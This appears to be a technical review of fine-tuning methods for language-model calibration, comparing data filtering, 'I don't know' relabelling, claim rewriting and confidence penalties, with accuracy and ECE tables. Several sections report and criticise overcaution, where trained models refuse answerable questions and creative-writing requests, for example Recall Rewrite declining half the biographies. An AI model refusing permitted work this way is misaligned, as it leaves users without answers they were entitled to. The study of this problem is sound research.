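Suppose a model's preferred option is right on 80 of 100 four-option training questions, and the model can't tell which 80. It makes one pass over the questions, and its accuracy on new questions is also 80 percent. For each treatment, the table gives the confidence in the preferred option that would minimize the loss.

| Treatment | Questions left | Best confidence |
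|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.80 |
| Drop all unknown questions | 80 | 1.00 |
| Drop a quarter of the known questions | 80 | 0.75 |
| Drop three quarters of the known questions | 40 | 0.50 |
| Replace unknown answers with "I don't know" | 100 | 0.80, with 0.20 on "I don't know" |
| Smooth the known labels over the options, $\beta = 0.1$ | 100 | 0.74 |

Only training on the untreated data gives the right confidence. With the "I don't know" labels, rescaling the probabilities over the four options would also turn 0.80 into 1.00. So these treatments can improve calibration only by offsetting some other error, such as overconfidence from the starting model or from repeated passes over the data.

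### Dropping unknown or known examples

Gekhman and colleagues found that dropping unknown examples protects accuracy in long training runs. They add that the developers of Llama 3 matched their instruction data to what the model had learned in pretraining. But the calculation above and the OpenBookQA experiments suggest that this kind of filtering makes models more overconfident.

The opposite treatment, dropping known examples, gave inconsistent results. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, deleting 25 percent of the known data lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge but raised it on OpenBookQA. Accuracy improved as the researchers deleted more.

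This could still be consistent with their finding that ECE rises with the share of known questions, because deleting a quarter of the known questions changes that share very little. If 80 percent of the questions are known, the share falls only to 75 percent, and reaching an even split would require deleting three quarters of the known questions. The OpenBookQA test also has only 500 questions, so a small change in ECE could be noise.

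Any method that removes data by familiarity needs random deletion as a control, to show the effect of having less data. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compares difficulty-based selection with random samples of 1 to 75 percent of three multiple-choice datasets, and argues that covering the range of the data matters more than selecting by difficulty.

### Training in stages on partly mastered facts

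Developers can also train on MaybeKnown facts, which the model answers correctly with only some prompts. *Gradual Learning* starts with these facts. When accuracy stops improving, the method sorts all the facts again and trains on those that are now MaybeKnown, along with a fifth of the HighlyKnown ones to limit forgetting.

The second sorting helps because some facts become easier to recall without any training on them. After the first stage, 11 percent of the facts that Qwen2-7B had rarely or never recalled correctly moved to a higher category. About half of this shift may be noise, since 5 percent moved up when Li and colleagues simply repeated the test.

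The second stage raised accuracy only slightly, from 33.0 to 33.8 percent for Qwen2-7B and from 39.2 to 39.6 percent for Llama 3 8B, and a third stage added nothing. The study did not compare confidence with accuracy. Labels for partly mastered facts sometimes match the model's first choice and sometimes don't, so training on them might avoid the extremes in the table. Replaying well-known facts would raise confidence again.

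### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Relabelling keeps the unknown questions but removes the facts the model would have to make up. Kang and colleagues showed, using a control with randomly placed labels, that the new labels must go to unfamiliar questions. They identified those questions in TriviaQA by counting the wrong answers among 12 samples.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used a much cruder estimate of what a model knows. They had a base model answer each training question once and treated every wrong answer as missing knowledge. In one version of their method, they replaced the reference answers to those questions with expressions such as "It is not known", then trained the model for one epoch. They tested the models on MMLU and on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. Multiplying the share of questions a model answered by its accuracy on them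 gives the share of all questions it answered correctly, which can be compared across models to see how many correct answers were lost to refusals.

| Model and test | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Right, of all questions | Right after ordinary SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel | 44.1% | 86.0% | 37.9% | 63.7% |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel | 44.0% | 87.1% | 38.3% | 66.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | 9.6% | 46.4% | 4.4% | 33.3% |
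| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 42.5% | 57.5% | 24.4% | 43.0% |

On ParaRel, the models were very accurate on the questions they answered, but they gave far fewer right answers than after ordinary SFT. The crude estimate is probably part of the reason. LLaMA-7B answered 37.8 percent of the ParaRel test questions correctly before fine-tuning and 63.7 percent after ordinary SFT, although those questions were not in the training data. Many of its early failures must have come from not knowing the expected form of the answer, or which answers were common, rather than from missing facts, and relabelling taught it to refuse such questions.

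Gekhman and colleagues lost fewer right answers for each wrong answer they removed when they used SliCK to choose which questions to relabel. They relabelled the unknown half of a training set and stopped training early. The model then answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Compared with training on the ordinary labels, wrong answers fell from 57 to 22 percent of all questions, while right answers fell from 43 to 36 percent. For LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, removing 30 points of wrong answers had also removed 26 points of right ones. The models and datasets differ, so the comparison only suggests that a better estimate of what the model knows helps.

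Relabelling also limited the damage from long training. After 50 epochs, accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8 percent. The model answered slightly fewer questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell by 1.9 points, compared with 4.2 points under ordinary labels.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) gives two causes of excessive refusal. Questions that look alike to the model can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so one keeps its answer while the other is relabelled "I don't know". The model's knowledge also changes during training, so it may become able to answer a question still labelled "I don't know". The facts that moved up a category in *Gradual Learning* are examples of this.

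The main version of R-Tuning keeps every reference answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. On unfamiliar ParaRel topics, this gave LLaMA-13B a higher average precision than ordinary SFT (77.3 against 64.1), but LLaMA-7B a lower one (74.6 against 78.1). Average precision also rises with accuracy, so it does not measure discrimination alone, and it does not measure the level of confidence.

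A weakness of these labels is that the model never sees an example of doubt about a wrong answer. During training, "I am unsure" always follows a correct reference answer to a question the model had got wrong, so the model learns which questions are hard.

Zhang and colleagues also tried labels that need no reference answers. They sampled ten answers per question, then labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure and the rest as sure. They report that this improved ECE. The method labels half the questions as sure whether the model gets 20 or 80 percent of the questions right, and it labels a question as sure when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

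### Rewriting demonstrations to fit the model's knowledge

A long answer can mix facts that are familiar to the model with facts that aren't, so a single label for the whole answer is too coarse. *Stick to What You Know* uses Qwen3-4B-Base to compare several ways of rewriting 3,468 OpenAssistant demonstrations. FLAME, an older method, replaces the reference answers to factual prompts with the base model's own. UNIT-cut removes claims to which the model gives a low probability, but that probability is sensitive to a claim's phrasing and position in the text.

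The new method Recall Rewrite tests each claim separately. Another model writes five questions about the claim, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. A rewriting model then removes the claims that fail, or writes a refusal if too little is left.

The researchers checked the facts in the models' descriptions of 500 people or things (WildHalu) and their biographies of 500 people.

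| Training answers | Supported claims, WildHalu | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 36.0% | 4 |
| Base model's own (FLAME) | 73.0% | 34.0% | 6 |
| Base model's own, fact-checked and rewritten | 80.1% | 42.3% | 6 |
| Original without low-probability claims (UNIT-cut) | 81.2% | 45.1% | 3 |
| Original with recalled claims only (Recall Rewrite) | 84.2% | 56.2% | 252 |

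Training a model on its own answers was not enough, because it also reinforces the errors in them. Recall Rewrite made the models' claims more reliable, but the models refused to write half the biographies, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

In a controlled experiment, researchers kept the prompts and the 302 refusals fixed and changed only the share of known claims in the other answers. The model refused 214 biographies when those answers contained only known claims, 13 when they contained an even mix of known and unknown claims, and 4 when they contained only unknown claims. Refusal examples therefore had little effect when the other demonstrations included facts the model didn't know.

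The refusals were often misplaced. On a balanced set of answerable questions and questions about invented things, Recall Rewrite refused 79 percent of the unanswerable ones, compared with 51 percent after ordinary SFT. Its precision implies that it also refused 47 percent of the answerable ones, compared with 24 percent after ordinary SFT. In a test of instruction following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

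*Stick to What You Know* did not measure ECE, and one of its main scores counts a refusal as fully correct. Its results show fewer false claims per answer, which can happen without any improvement in calibration.

### Softening the loss on known examples

CogCalib, the method proposed in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, keeps every example and its answer. It adds a penalty on confidence only where the model already seems to know the answer:

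$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} \le t]\;\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$, which can be label smoothing, margin-based smoothing or an entropy penalty. The threshold $t$ separates known from unknown examples, and the method refits it as the model learns:

1. Train briefly with ordinary SFT so that the model picks up the style of the answers.
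2. At regular intervals, such as every epoch, run the model on a few hundred questions from the training set. Record whether each answer is right and the loss on its reference answer.
3. Try evenly spaced thresholds and keep the one with the highest sum of two rates, the share of right answers below the threshold and the share of wrong answers above it.
4. Continue training, adding the penalty to every example whose loss is at or below the threshold.

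With refitting, the penalty begins to apply to an initially unknown question once the model has learned its answer, which is when training on it no longer helps prevent overconfidence.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B with LoRA, trained and tested on each dataset. WG-S and WG-M are small and medium training sets from Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. The accuracy column compares ordinary SFT with the label-smoothing version.

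| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, SFT | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, margin | ECE, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8 → 85.6% | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4 → 81.6% | 16.5 | 12.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| WG-S | 78.0 → 80.1% | 20.5 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| WG-M | 84.5 → 84.5% | 14.8 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| BoolQ | 90.1 → 90.2% | 9.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 7.7 |

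The improvement carried over to new subjects. After training on OpenBookQA, ECE on six other tests ranged from 13.5 to 23.4 points with ordinary SFT, from 2.4 to 14.8 with label smoothing and from 2.8 to 9.5 with the entropy penalty. Training on HotpotQA gave similar results, and the entropy penalty raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 64.8 to 75.6 percent.

CogCalib also lowered ECE for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B, the largest model tested. But the new-subject results for Mistral and Llama 2 13B are identical in every cell, so one set must be a copying error. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, so it is unclear how CogCalib would affect a calibrated base model.

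### Does the targeting matter?

The researchers compared CogCalib with applying a uniform penalty to every example and with penalizing as many randomly chosen examples as there were known ones. CogCalib did best on both accuracy and ECE in most comparisons, and the other two methods lowered accuracy. In a separate test with 1,000 MedMCQA questions, penalizing unknown questions reduced accuracy on other subjects, while penalizing known questions had no significant effect.

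This is reasonable evidence that targeting protects accuracy. Targeting should help calibration less when most questions are known. In the example with 100 questions, smoothing every label gives a best confidence of 0.745, almost the same as the 0.74 from smoothing only the known ones.

Much of the lower ECE seems to come from a cap on confidence. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* measures confidence in multiple choice as the highest probability of any first token, without rescaling over the options. Smoothing over the whole vocabulary limits this measure but barely limits rescaled option confidence. When the margin is zero, the margin penalty's target confidence is one minus the penalty's weight. The table shows ARC-Challenge results for different weights.

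| Weight | Target confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 80.3% | 12.6 | 92.9 |
| 0.075 | 92.5% | 81.9% | 8.9 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 81.6% | 6.2 | 87.8 |
| 0.125 | 87.5% | 82.3% | 2.4 | 84.7 |

If the model is overconfident throughout, the last column is its mean confidence, which stays about two or three points below the target. The best weight is then the one that brings the target closest to accuracy. This would also explain why label smoothing did well on BoolQ, where accuracy was 90 percent, but left an ECE of 14.8 on psychology questions, where ordinary SFT had 73 percent accuracy.

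The entropy penalty was less predictable. On ARC-Challenge, it gave an ECE of 7.2 at a weight of 0.1, but 15.7 at 0.075 and 15.9 at 0.125, both worse than temperature scaling.

The temperature-scaling baseline was weak too. On OpenBookQA, ECE was still 9.9 after scaling, although a higher temperature could have lowered mean confidence to the model's accuracy. A better-fitted temperature might match CogCalib on the training task. AUROC would show whether CogCalib does more than lower confidence, but the comparisons include only accuracy and ECE.

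### Other methods that measure calibration

Most papers on recent selection methods report only task performance, but a few on related methods also report calibration. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie and colleagues use an early model as an anchor, without dividing examples into known and unknown. One term in their loss preserves the uncertainty in the early model's predictions, and another preserves the uncertainty reflected in its internal features.

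*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses repeated samples to label stated confidence, but first converts the agreement between samples into observed accuracy. If answers with 90 percent agreement are right 70 percent of the time, for example, the label is 70 percent. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw agreement instead, its stated confidence was too high because agreement between its samples overstated their accuracy. Converting agreement into accuracy addresses a limitation of Eikema and colleagues' faithful hedges, which present a consistent wrong answer as certain.

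*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) keeps the data unchanged and adjusts the learning rate according to the loss. It tested stated confidence on TruthfulQA, where many familiar answers are wrong. Training the pretrained model on one task worsened its Brier score by 14.7 points with ordinary SFT and by 9.1 points with the new method.
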